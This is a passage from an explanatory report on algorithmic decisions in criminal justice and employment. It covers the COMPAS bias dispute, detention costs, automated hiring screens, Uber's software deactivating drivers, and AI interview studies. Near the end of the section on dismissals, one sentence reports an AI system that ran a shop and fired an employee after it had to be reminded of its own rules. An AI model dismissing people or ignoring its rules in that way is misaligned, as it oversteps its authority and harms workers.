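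A more serious problem was that the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, which let them adjust. A judge may wait months to learn whether a defendant came back, and never finds out whether the people she jails would have. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially large when the volunteers got no feedback.

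Scientific American reported that researchers from the original study disputed the new results. Neither experiment settles how judges compare with risk scores, because the volunteers were not judges and worked from short, tidy descriptions. Judges also read police reports and victims' statements and listen to lawyers, which gives them more information but also more chances to be distracted by details that don't predict anything.

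### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had followed more than 7,000 people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. Among those who were not arrested again within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

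Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, according to the government technology publication GCN (2018). In ProPublica's data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again.

Both sides can be right because they divide by different groups. ProPublica started with people who did not reoffend and asked how many had been flagged. Northpointe started with people who had been flagged and asked how many reoffended. Four quantities connect the two calculations:

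- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Start with a group in which a share p reoffends. The tool correctly flags p × TPR of the group. Since these people are a share PPV of everyone it flags, it flags p × TPR / PPV in total. The people it flags wrongly are the fraction 1 − PPV of that total. Dividing them by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives

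FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 60% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups have different base rates.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Total flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
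| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **10%** |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, as Northpointe would want. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group, which is ProPublica's complaint. If the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot have the same positive predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate for both unless it makes no false positives or flags no one who reoffends.

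The real figures follow the same pattern. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in ProPublica's data were arrested again. If PPV and TPR are held at the white defendants' values of 59% and 52%, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 23% at the white defendants' base rate and about 38% at the Black defendants' base rate. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

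A court could narrow the gap by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same predicted risk differently because of their race. Lawson and colleagues (2024) distinguish disparate impact, which is an unequal result such as this gap, from test bias, in which a score works differently for different groups. A tool can pass a check for test bias and still lead courts to jail far more innocent people from one group than from another.

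The arithmetic also relies on recorded rates of rearrest. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who commit the same crimes, those rates exaggerate the difference in reoffending between the groups. Northpointe's defence would then show only that defendants with the same score are equally likely to be rearrested. A Black defendant could still be less likely to commit another crime than a white defendant with the same score.

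### Needless detention and avoidable crime

A judge's mistake can harm a victim, if she releases someone who then commits a crime, or the defendant, if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The jailed defendant loses his freedom for nothing, and the harm can last.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County who were assigned to stricter or more lenient bail judges largely by chance. Among defendants whom some judges would have released and others detained, early release reduced the probability of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer pleaded guilty. A jailed defendant may plead guilty because that is the quickest way home, even if he had a good chance at trial. Early release also raised the probability of having a formal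 job three to four years later by about 9 percentage points.

Released defendants committed more crime while their cases were pending but less afterwards, with no clear net effect on crime. Jail may therefore postpone some offences instead of preventing them, and losing a job makes it harder to avoid crime later. These results apply to borderline defendants, whose treatment a risk score is most likely to change, and may not hold for the most dangerous ones.

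A lender's break-even rule can also be applied to detention. Suppose detaining someone costs D, including the harm to him and the cost of the cell, and the offence he might commit would cost F. Detention is worth it only if his chance of offending is greater than D / F. If detention costs $10,000, an offence that would cost its victim $40,000 justifies it only when the chance is above 25%. A missed hearing that costs the court $1,000 wouldn't justify detention even if it were certain, and the court would do better to send a reminder or arrange a lift. A tool that combines missed hearings and violence in one score hides this difference, which is a good reason for the PSA to report them separately.

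Judges also have a personal reason to err toward detention, since only their mistaken releases become public. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. She found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, and argues that this is partly because the recommendations shield judges from some of the blame if a defendant goes on to commit a crime. If she is right, some defendants are in jail because a judge feared being blamed for releasing them, and better predictions alone would not get them released.

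## How much of hiring and firing is decided without a person?

Employers have automated rejection much further than hiring. For a popular job, software can turn down nearly all the applicants before an employee reads anything, whereas a bail judge rules on every defendant. A manager usually still interviews the people who get offers, and managers probably also make most decisions to dismiss employees. Uber is the best-documented exception among online platforms. The Dutch data protection regulator found that Uber's software had suspended drivers, and in some cases removed them permanently, without anyone checking.

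### One vacancy from start to finish

Suppose a company has ten trainee jobs in customer service and receives 2,000 applications. It uses all the common screening tools in turn, which is probably more than most employers use.

| Stage | Applicants | Turned down | Who considers the people turned down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility questions | 2,000 | 200 | Nobody |
| CV score | 1,800 | 800 | Nobody |
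| Games | 1,000 | 418 | Nobody |
| Recorded interview, ranked by software | 582 | 522 | Nobody |
| Recruiter's review of the top 60 | 60 | 30 | A recruiter |
| Meeting with a manager | 30 | 20 | A manager |

A manager chose all ten trainees, but software alone turned down 1,940 of the 2,000 applicants, or 97%. If the recruiter had watched all 582 interviews, software alone would have turned down 71%.

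The British employers who spoke to the ICO used these tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs, where applicants have little experience to compare. A company that screens trainee applicants with software may still have a person read every application for a senior post.

### Eligibility questions and CV filters

Employers apply a fixed rule to each answer to an eligibility question, and many apply similar rules to the CV. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study of hiring in the United States, the UK and Germany, describes recruiting software that excludes people without a degree or with a gap in full-time employment, whatever their other qualifications.

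A gap in employment is a much weaker reason to reject an applicant than a missing work permit, because the permit is required for the job and a gap is only a rough sign of how well someone might do it. A rule that automatically rejects applicants with gaps would exclude a bookkeeper who spent a year caring for her father, and a recruiter who never saw her CV could not consider her reason for the gap.

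### How a language model scores a CV

Older CV software searches for particular words. If the job description says "payroll" and an applicant writes that she "ran the wages for 40 staff", a keyword search does not find a match. A language model can match the two phrases because they have similar meanings.

One way to turn this into a score is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software makes one list for the job description and one for each CV, then compares them, often by calculating their cosine similarity:

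similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. To find a · b, the software multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The length of a list, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the job description is (3, 4, 0), a CV at (4, 3, 0) scores 24 / 25, or 0.96, and a CV at (0, 3, 4) scores 12 / 25, or 0.48, so the software ranks the first CV higher. The score measures how closely a CV resembles the advertisement, so an applicant can raise her score by copying phrases from it.

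Another method is to give a language model the job description, the CV and a list of criteria, and have it mark the applicant on each one. Suppose payroll experience counts for 50% of the total, spreadsheet skills for 30% and customer service for 20%. The model gives the applicant 4, 5 and 2 out of 5:

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.9 out of 5, or 78%

The pass mark is 70%, so she passes. If the model had given her 3 for payroll, her total would have been 68% and the software would have rejected her.

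The 78% is not the probability that she will do the job well. The calculation doesn't use evidence of how past employees with similar CVs performed unless the employer adds it. The model generates its marks as text, and they can change if someone rewords the instructions, or sometimes if the same model is simply run again. It can also write a reason for each mark, which a recruiter can check against the CV, but that reason may not describe what produced the mark.

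The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer may reject anyone who scores below its threshold before a recruiter can review the application. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives an example in which software emails a rejection to everyone below the pass mark and ranks the rest. The hiring manager then interviews the highest scorers and rejects the others by hand, without considering each application. The ICO counts both groups of rejections as automated decisions.

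### Games and tests

Some employers ask applicants to play short online games or take a personality test. Pymetrics, which sold game-based screening, built 16 games to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics' models scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

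To build a model for a job, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer. It then trained the model to tell their results apart from those of random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual dividing line between "recommend" and "do not recommend". A high score meant that the applicant had played more like the chosen employees than like the random group. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

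On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection because each position received an average of 2,404 applications, more than any employer could realistically read. The assumption is reasonable, but the data record pymetrics's recommendations, not what the employers did next. Some clients divided the scores into more categories, such as red, yellow and green. Earlier research cited in the study found that when there were fewer applications, people ranked in the bottom half were still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the time.

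Pymetrics kept applicants' game results and reused them if they applied for another position on its platform within 330 days. Someone who played badly because she was ill could therefore have the same results used in several applications, and a recruiter looking at her score could not tell why it was low.

### Recorded and AI-led interviews

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera without an interviewer. In an AI-led interview, a chatbot or synthetic voice asks the questions and may add follow-ups based on the answers. In both, the software can transcribe speech and mark the text against criteria, much as it would mark a CV. An applicant for a customer service job might get marks for describing a complaint, explaining what she did about it and saying how it ended.

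The ICO found employers scoring written answers and transcripts of video and in-person interviews. Some tools also assessed the language, tone and content of people's speech to predict their personality types. The ICO found no employers using AI to process biometric data, for instance to detect emotions in a video.

A recruiter can check the software's score by playing the recording of the interview. If the software transcribes "I led the audit" as "I left the audit", the applicant may lose marks for leadership. A human interviewer would probably have understood the applicant or asked them to repeat it. If the recruiter watches only the top-ranked interviews, nobody at the company hears what the lower-ranked applicants actually said.

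### The shortlist and the offer

People usually take over once the list is short. A recruiter compares the remaining applicants, managers meet some of them, and one manager decides who gets the job. The ICO does not regard that decision as solely automated if the manager bases it on a face-to-face interview, whether she appoints or rejects the applicant.

The earlier scores can still influence the interviewer. If she knows before the interviews that the software rated one candidate 92 and another 71, she may be more forgiving of the first candidate's weak answers. But she hears both candidates and can change her mind about them, which she can't do for an applicant whose name she never saw.

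### How many employers reject people this way?

The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, was that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process (Carter 2026, a legal commentary on the report). More than 30 employers gave evidence voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them.

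The finding rests partly on signs that human review was more limited than employers said. Most said that hiring managers reviewed the scores, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants, like the manager who only glanced at the reds. Employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

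"Many" does not specify a percentage, and because employers chose whether to take part, the sample could mislead in either direction. Employers that already used automated tools may have been more likely to participate, which would make the practice look more common than it is. But employers with the weakest safeguards had the most reason to decline.

The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. This comes closer to measuring automated rejection, but the figure is a share of the professionals surveyed, not of the applicants they reject. Those professionals could also be using very different systems, from one that scores personality to one that only checks for a driving licence.

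### Where the 90% figure comes from

People discussing American hiring often cite a much higher figure. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, write that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The figure probably comes from *Hidden Workers*, which Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture published in September 2021.

For that study, Fuller and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the UK and Germany. More than 90% of the employers surveyed used recruiting software to "initially filter or rank" candidates. The figure was 94% for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills jobs. These results cover all three countries, not the United States alone.

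The words "filter or rank" also cover different practices. Suppose three employers each receive 500 applications. One has its software reject everyone who scores below 60. Another sorts the applications by score, and a recruiter reads the top 50. At the third, a recruiter reads all 500 but starts with the highest scores. All three belong in the 90%, even though the third employer's software rejects nobody. A simple filter that removes people without a degree would also count.

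Future of Work Hub's *Hidden workers* takes a different figure from the same study, summarising it as finding that as many as 75% of employers rely on automated hiring technology. Neither figure is the share of applicants whom software rejects. Bommasani and colleagues also quote a figure with the same problem, that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, were using algorithms from the interview software company HireVue in May 2023. A company is included in that 60% whether it screens all its applicants this way or only its summer interns.

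The Harvard study has some evidence that employers miss people they would want to hire. Of the employers surveyed, 88% agreed that their process screens out qualified high-skills candidates who do not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% said the same about middle-skills candidates. These percentages count employers, so they do not show what share of qualified candidates is rejected. Software is also not the only cause, because a recruiter applying the same criteria by hand would reject many of the same people.

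To measure automated rejection, a survey would have to ask employers how many applications they rejected and how many of those an employee had considered. Employers that record which files their recruiters open could estimate the second number, although a recruiter may open a file without reading it.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, confirms the amount and the main findings. Uber generally treats its drivers as self-employed, so deactivation is not usually a dismissal in the legal sense, but a deactivated driver can no longer earn money through the app.

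Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If it detected signs of fraud, it suspended the driver's account. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives the examples of drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare and drivers who seemed to accept trips they did not intend to complete. Low customer ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal.

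*When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Dutch regulator as saying that "there was no human assessment" in automated decisions Uber made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. It said Uber had since stopped both violations.

The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

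Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The last claim contradicts the regulator's finding about drivers with low ratings. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That wording suggests Uber once did so, but it is the outlet's paraphrase, not a quotation from the company.

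Temporary deactivations would matter even if Uber is right about the permanent ones. Suppose software suspends a driver on Monday for an apparent detour, and on Thursday an employee sees that a road was closed and restores the account. If the driver normally earns €150 a day, he has lost €450 even though the review corrected the mistake. This is full automation with review afterwards. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first.

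Uber argued that the fine was too high, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low customer ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count excludes other years and all suspensions for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total number of affected drivers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine was about 1.85% of that, less than half of the 4% maximum.

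The regulator says Uber has already appealed, according to Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*. The appeal should test the disputed claim that software alone removed low-rated drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The fine could also be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the value of announced fines under the EU's data protection law had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

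### Why employers automate rejection first

An employer with many applicants loses little by rejecting a good one. Suppose 240 of the 2,000 applicants for the ten trainee jobs would do the work well, and the software wrongly rejects 200 of them. The company still has 40 good candidates, so the mistakes harm the rejected applicants more than the company. Reading the 1,940 applications that the software turned down would take 97 hours at three minutes each, and might not lead to noticeably better hires.

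Offers are different because there are only ten of them. If a manager spends three hours on each person she hires, that takes 30 hours, and avoiding one bad hire could save the company months of wages and training. A bad hire is also easy to notice, unlike a wrongful rejection.

Automatic rejection is less useful when good applicants are scarce. If 12 people apply for a specialist engineering job and only two could do it, a filter that rejects one of those two removes half the suitable candidates. Reading all 12 applications takes 36 minutes, so automating the rejections would save the employer very little time and could leave the job empty for months.

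Dismissals also give a company little work to automate, because a manager usually decides about one person at a time. The manager may know things that no performance score records, such as that the employee spent the past month training two new colleagues. The company has already paid to recruit and train the employee, and a wrongful dismissal can lead to a legal claim. These are good reasons to expect managers to make most dismissal decisions, but they don't show how many managers actually make.

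Deactivating a driver on a platform such as Uber is in some ways more like rejecting one of 2,000 applicants than dismissing someone from an office. The platform has thousands of drivers and the same kinds of data on all of them. Its software already offers them trips, so it can stop doing so without a manager meeting the driver. If one driver is removed, another can usually take the passenger.

Ordinary workplaces could move in the same direction if they collect similar data. A warehouse might use software to count the parcels each employee packs and send a manager a weekly list of people to dismiss. If the manager signs the list without looking into the reasons, the software has in effect made the decisions. The Next Web also mentions a 2026 case in which an AI system running a shop fired an employee, after it had to be reminded of its own rules. One case doesn't show how common this is,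 but it shows that an employer outside ride-hailing can give software the power to dismiss someone.

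## Do automated hiring screens choose well?

Nobody knows whether most hiring software chooses well, because employers rarely learn how the people it rejected would have done the job. In a few experiments, software matched or beat recruiters at conducting interviews, scoring them and picking CVs. But the largest study of a screen in everyday use, which covered 4.2 million applications, found that for some jobs the screen recommended Black and Asian applicants at much lower rates than other applicants. It also rejected some people for every job they applied for. The researchers could not test whether the people it recommended were better workers.

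### Three ways to judge a screen

An employer can judge a screen by how well the people it picks do the job, how long they stay, or whether experienced recruiters would have chosen them too. These measures can give different results. An overqualified graduate might be the best worker in a call centre but leave after two months. A screen trained on performance would pick her, while one trained on retention would reject her. A screen trained to copy past recruiters would repeat their decisions about similar applicants, even if those decisions were wrong.

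Employers often settle for whichever measure they already have. They have a recruiter's decision on every old application and payroll records of how long people stayed. Performance is harder to measure, since few jobs produce anything as countable as sales, and a manager's rating may reflect the manager as much as the employee. Pymetrics, which screened applicants with online games, instead measured how closely an applicant's play resembled that of employees the client had chosen. A model built this way picks up whatever those employees have in common, whether or not it helps them do the job.

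The selective labels problem affects all of these measures except agreement with recruiters. Researchers can avoid it by assigning applicants at random to two hiring processes and counting how many good employees each one produces. They can also follow all the applicants, including the rejected ones, to see how they fare elsewhere.

### The four-fifths rule

A screen can also be unfair to a group of applicants, and this is easier to measure because it requires only the screen's decisions. Under US guidelines, a screen has adverse impact when one group's selection rate is far enough below another's to call for scrutiny. Under the four-fifths rule, the warning sign is a rate below 80% of the most-selected group's. The difference must also be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance.

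In the pymetrics data studied by Bommasani and colleagues, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The study's table gives 0.84, apparently because it compares Black applicants with the most-selected group in each position, which was not always white applicants. That ratio also passes, and pymetrics researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

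But the guidelines are meant for one job at one employer, and pooled figures can hide large differences between jobs. In this invented example, a vendor screens applicants for two positions:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.17 |
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
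| Both together | 220 of 400 (55%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.92 |

The vendor passes overall, although its finance model fails badly. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse model's results.

To check that the finance result isn't chance, the researchers' method divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

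Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the finance job, p is 50% and the standard error is 0.05, so z = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would give a z of about 1.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

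Bommasani and colleagues ran this test on each of the 772 positions that had enough data on Black applicants, and 136 of them, or 17.6%, showed adverse impact. Some of these would be false alarms, because hundreds of tests will produce a few significant results by chance. After a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, 82 positions remained, or 10.6%. The corrected count was 47 of 883 positions, or 5.3%, for Asian applicants and four of 877 for white applicants.

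Those 82 positions received 25.87% of the applications that Black applicants submitted, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the research team's own summary, gives the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications. If the models behind the flagged positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have passed another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

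These counts are probably too low, since only about 40% of applicants reported their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did. Pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model before using it, and the games did not ask about race. How an applicant plays can still be indirectly related to race, for instance through age, schooling or familiarity with computer games, but the study did not identify what caused the disparities.

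It is less clear how the models compare with human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent fictitious CVs to large American companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. The CVs were designed to be equally good, so the experiment measured unequal treatment of similar applicants. The four-fifths rule compares all applicants, whatever their abilities, so the 7% and the 10.6% cannot be compared.

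Adverse impact also doesn't prove that a screen chooses badly. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and did not test whether the games predict performance. An employer may have a reason to use the games despite the disparity if they do predict performance, though it should still look for an equally good test that excludes fewer people. If they don't, the employer is turning away Black and Asian applicants without getting better workers.

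### Rejected everywhere

An applicant who fails one company's screen can normally try another, but this helps less if both companies buy their software from the same vendor. Among pymetrics applicants, 10% of those who applied for four positions (roughly 3,600 people) were not recommended for any of them. The figure was 4% for those who applied for exactly ten, but only 522 people did, so that is about 21 people.

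Some applicants would be rejected by every position by chance, even if the decisions were independent. If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in this data, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them (0.418⁴). For ten positions, it would be about one person in 6,000. The researchers did this calculation more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected by all positions was higher than this baseline.

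Decisions by pymetrics would be linked for at least two reasons. First, 42 models served more than one employer, so anyone who applied with the same game results to two employers that shared a model got the same score twice. Second, and more often, employers used different models that drew on the same stored results. If two models both give higher scores for quick reactions, a slow player will do badly with both.

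When many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed that it can lead to worse decisions overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any one organisation's own method, partly because separate methods make separate mistakes. Suppose recruiters at three employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants, independently of one another. A good applicant who tries all three has a 2.7% chance of being rejected everywhere. If all three switch to a shared screen that wrongly rejects only 20%, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but the applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere rises to 20%. In the US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant says he was repeatedly rejected in this way.

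The pymetrics results fit the theory, but differences in ability could also explain them. Weak applicants would fail repeatedly even with ten careful, independent recruiters, and the independence baseline doesn't account for this. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address the problem by running the same analysis on the fictitious CVs in Kline, Rose and Walters's data, where the rates of total rejection were close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had made those CVs about equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons for human recruiters to reject the same person. The comparison therefore can't show that people spread their rejections more evenly among real applicants. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of information about quality affects this finding, though not the one about adverse impact.

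In a simulation that would be impossible with human recruiters, they also asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, which produced results for 939. Each of these people received at least 52 recommendations, so the vendor had not blacklisted any of them outright. But an applicant would have to apply widely to benefit. When the researchers limited each person to models used by applicants with overlapping choices, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. 84% of applicants applied for only one pymetrics position.

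### When AI asks the questions

The pymetrics study covers decisions on millions of people but has no information about their work. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports how the people hired did at work, though in its experiment recruiters, not the AI, made every hiring decision. The experiment, run with a recruitment company in the Philippines, assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to be interviewed by a person or an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive.

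The voice agent combined a language model with software that turned speech into text and text into speech. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. It then followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as night shifts, past jobs and career goals, and asked follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the transcript, recording and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

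In the first version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), recruiters made offers to 8.7% of the people assigned to a human interviewer (1,179 of 13,557) and 9.7% of those assigned to the AI (3,904 of 40,103). The offer rate was therefore 12% higher with the AI, or about ten more offers for every 1,000 applicants. The share who started work was 18% higher with the AI, and the share who started and stayed at least a month was 17% higher.

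These last two figures count everyone who was assigned an interviewer, so they include the effect of the extra offers and don't mean that the AI's hires were 17% more likely to stay. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there after a month. A 12% rise in offers and a 6% rise in that start rate multiply to about 19%, close to the reported 18%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain in starts came from making more offers.

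The extra offers are still good for the company. Lowering hiring standards usually brings in more people who quit or fail the final checks, and that did not happen here. Because the experiment assigned applicants at random, the researchers could compare the results of each process without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

The AI may have done better because it was more consistent. It covered enough of the required topics in 42% of interviews, against 39% for recruiters, and its transcripts contained more of the features that had predicted offers in interviews by recruiters. Recruiters gave its applicants more medium scores and fewer low ones, while the share of high scores did not change. Having different interviewers and scorers may also have helped. Recruiters scored the interviews they conducted, whereas a recruiter who had not spoken to the applicant scored each of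 the AI's interviews. A company could do this without AI by having recruiters score one another's interviews, but the experiment did not test that.

Applicants mostly accepted the AI interviewer. When given the choice, 78% picked it, and they had lower average test scores than those who asked for a person. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person, although only 14% of the people invited completed the survey. About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, warns that even a fluent AI interviewer can ask irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

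The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month, in an industry where many people leave within a year, so staying for a month is a modest test of a good hire. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. After the study ended, he took an unpaid post as chief AI economist at the recruitment company. He and Henkel had registered the design in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) before the experiment began, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

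### When AI scores the answers

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a screen. The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in 2024. Of the applicants, 1,019 recorded answers to five set questions. A widely used commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, and four professional recruiters scored the recordings using the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the applicants.

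This avoids the selective labels problem, since an applicant whom neither the AI nor the recruiters liked could still find a job elsewhere and appear in the data. But it is a loose test, because moving to a new job or role depends on luck, contacts and the local economy as well as ability, and it doesn't measure whether anyone did the new job well.

About 44% of the applicants had a new job or role a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation above average were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, at about 51%. The same difference in a recruiter's score predicted an increase of 3.9 points. When the researchers put both scores into one calculation, the AI score accounted for 6.8 points and the recruiter's for only 0.9, so the recruiters added little that the AI had missed. The gap between those two figures was significant only at the 10% level, which leaves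 some doubt about its size.

Neither score was a strong predictor of who found a new job. The AI's score explained 2% of the variation, and the recruiters' explained 0.6%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That is near the bottom of the range for the risk scores that courts use. An employer that rejected everyone in the bottom half of the AI's ranking would have turned away many people whom other employers later hired.

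The AI's developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. A model that copies human ratings can still outperform an individual recruiter because it leaves out much of the variation from one rating to the next. The New York model of judges' bail decisions probably left out similar variation.

Avery and colleagues found signs of this variation in the recruiters' scores. A recruiter who liked the first answer tended to like all five. The correlations between the first score and the later ones were above 0.80 for recruiters, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Adding the later scores hardly improved the recruiters' predictions, while the AI's improved with each question. The recruiters' scores also rose over the working day and became less predictive. The study included only four recruiters, though, so others might do better or worse.

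The two methods also favoured different people. Men were 59% of the applicants who recorded answers, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Applicants from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up about 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. The AI's scores predicted new jobs about equally well for men and women and for each ethnic group. This result differs from the one for pymetrics, which is a reason not to assume that all hiring software favours the same groups.

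The recorded interviews also put off many applicants. The researchers assigned applicants at random to a recorded interview, a live video call or no interview at all. Only 40% of those invited to record answers did so, while 68% attended the live call and 85% of those with no interview clicked a link to confirm that they were still interested. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 40% completed the recorded interview, against 70% for the live call and 89% for the link. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to finish. It made little difference whether the invitation said that an AI or a person would do the scoring, so the format seems to have put people off more than the AI did.

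A separate survey of 606 people with suitable skills suggested two reasons for the difference in completion between recorded and live interviews. They thought recorded interviews were less fair, and they expected more competition because they thought the employer would invite 35% of applicants to a recorded interview, compared with 21% to a live one. The live-interview group in the main experiment had only 94 people, but the difference in completion was large. If the best applicants never record an interview, an employer could hire worse people even with a tool that ranks applicants better than its recruiters do.

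### Picking CVs

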